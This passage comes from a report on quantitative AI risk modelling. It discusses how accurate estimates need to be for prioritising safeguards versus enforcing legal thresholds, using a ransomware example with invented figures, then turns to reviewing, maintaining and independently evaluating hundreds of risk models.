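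Explicit numbers also reveal disagreements that words hide. Two experts may both call a risk "serious" when one means 0.1% and the other 25%. Lohn accepts part of this reply, since he advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities. He wants them to ask two more questions as well: how strong the evidence for the outcome is, and how strong the evidence against it is. This adds little work when officials ask about one risk, but it would triple the number of questions in a study that already needs 900 estimates.

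### How accurate an estimate has to be

Jackson and colleagues argue that how accurate an estimate needs to be depends on what it is for. Two models may disagree about total risk but agree about which measures would help most, and this agreement can be enough to set priorities. The invented figures below are two models' estimates of the same yearly losses from ransomware.

| | Model A | Model B |
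|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20 million | $200 million |
| Loss prevented by better backups | $8 million | $60 million |
| Loss prevented by staff training | $5 million | $40 million |
| Loss prevented by faster software updates | $2 million | $30 million |

The two models' totals differ by a factor of ten, but both rank the measures in the same order. If the three measures cost the same and an agency can afford only one, it should choose backups whichever model is right. An error that multiplies every figure by the same amount would not change the order either.

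The ranking doesn't show whether backups are worth their cost. If they cost $10 million a year, the agency should buy them under Model B but not under Model A. If the three measures have different costs, the best value for money may also depend on the model. If backups cost $8 million and software updates cost $3 million, backups offer the better return in Model A and updates in Model B. Rankings are therefore reliable despite large errors only if the errors affect all the options in much the same way.

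A legal threshold needs more accuracy because the estimated total determines whether an activity is allowed. With a limit of $100 million, the activity would be allowed under Model A's estimate but forbidden under Model B's. Jackson and colleagues' paper on thresholds criticises AI companies for using yes-or-no capability limits and vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few companies have used numbers. xAI defines catastrophic misuse as causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Magic includes a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks among its criteria. Numbers make a threshold clearer, but someone still has to estimate accurately whether a system exceeds it.

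Rae and colleagues explain that to show a risk is below a threshold, an estimate's error must be smaller than the gap between the estimate and the limit. If an aircraft may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours and the estimate is 0.8, the true rate can be at most 25% higher than the estimate without exceeding the limit. AI risk estimates are far less accurate than this, since simulated and human panels sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten on how much AI raises the total risk.

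A regulator could allow for this uncertainty by comparing the upper end of the range with the limit. If the limit is a 1% chance per year and a developer's estimate is 0.2%, with a range from 0.02% to 2%, the developer would have to add safeguards or gather more evidence. However, this rule favors developers whose ranges are too narrow. A developer whose simulated panel gave a range from 0.1% to 0.5% would pass, even if the range was narrow only because the panelists think alike. The regulator would therefore need its own check on the ranges, and some idea of which scenarios the total leaves out.

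Jackson and colleagues suggest using separate models for enforcing a threshold and for choosing safeguards. The first should be clear about what happens near the limit, while the second should represent how each safeguard interrupts an attack. An institution that uses one model for both may get misleading answers for at least one purpose. Separate models would avoid this, but someone would have to maintain both.

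### Who would review and maintain hundreds of models

A reviewer first needs to know what the assessors did. Rae and colleagues sort assessments into levels of maturity by their worst flaws. At level one, the record is too incomplete for anyone to tell how the assessors reached their answer. At level two, flaws in the analysis create far more uncertainty than the subject itself does. The assessors may have ignored human error, for instance, or skipped peer review. At level three, the two sources of uncertainty are about equal. Rae and colleagues describe the scheme as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

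Software could find many level-one flaws, such as a missing source or an unstated purpose, in hundreds of assessments at once. For a simulated panel, it could also check whether the record includes the prompts and the exact language model version. Higher levels need more judgement. A program can confirm that a report has a section on human error, but a specialist has to decide whether the section makes sense.

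If an institution has 300 models and each needs 40 hours of expert review a year, the reviews take 12,000 hours, or the full-time work of about six people. It could save time by starting with the parts that models share, where one mistake affects many models. If there are 20 shared parts and each takes 100 hours to review, reviewing all of them plus 30 models chosen at random would take 3,200 hours. If 10% of the models contain a serious error of their own, there is a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one. If the reviewers recognised the error, they would know to look further.

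To maintain the models, Jackson and colleagues propose keeping a register of each model's assumptions, the evidence for each one, and the modellers' confidence in it. When news arrives, the maintainers can look up which assumptions it affects. For instance, if more criminals follow Cl0p and stop encrypting files, the maintainers might find that 40 of the 300 models assume encryption and leave the other 260 unchanged. The maintainers also need access to incident reports and to records of how criminals use AI systems, some of which only the developers have.

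Some workshop participants thought that AI developers should build at least the basic risk models, because they should bear the cost of assessing their own systems. Outside evaluators would then challenge those models with independent information. An evaluator should not audit a developer that also pays it for other services. Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning evaluators at random, so that developers can't pick a lenient one. But random assignment wouldn't increase the number of specialists, and participants feared that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up with new risks.

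Reviewers need details that could also help attackers. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour tiered access, in which the public might see the general findings while trusted technical bodies see the detailed scenarios and parameters. Developers may also hesitate to report a danger they haven't yet fixed, for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. Legal protection for good-faith reports could help, as could a neutral organisation to receive them. Participants pointed to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, which began because companies were reluctant to give information directly to regulators.

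Someone would also have to combine the results of many independent models into advice for governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this for climate science, but participants noted that its need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. A similar body for AI would face such pressure from developers and from countries competing to lead in AI. A smaller group of specialists could work faster, but might struggle to win trust or get the information it needs.
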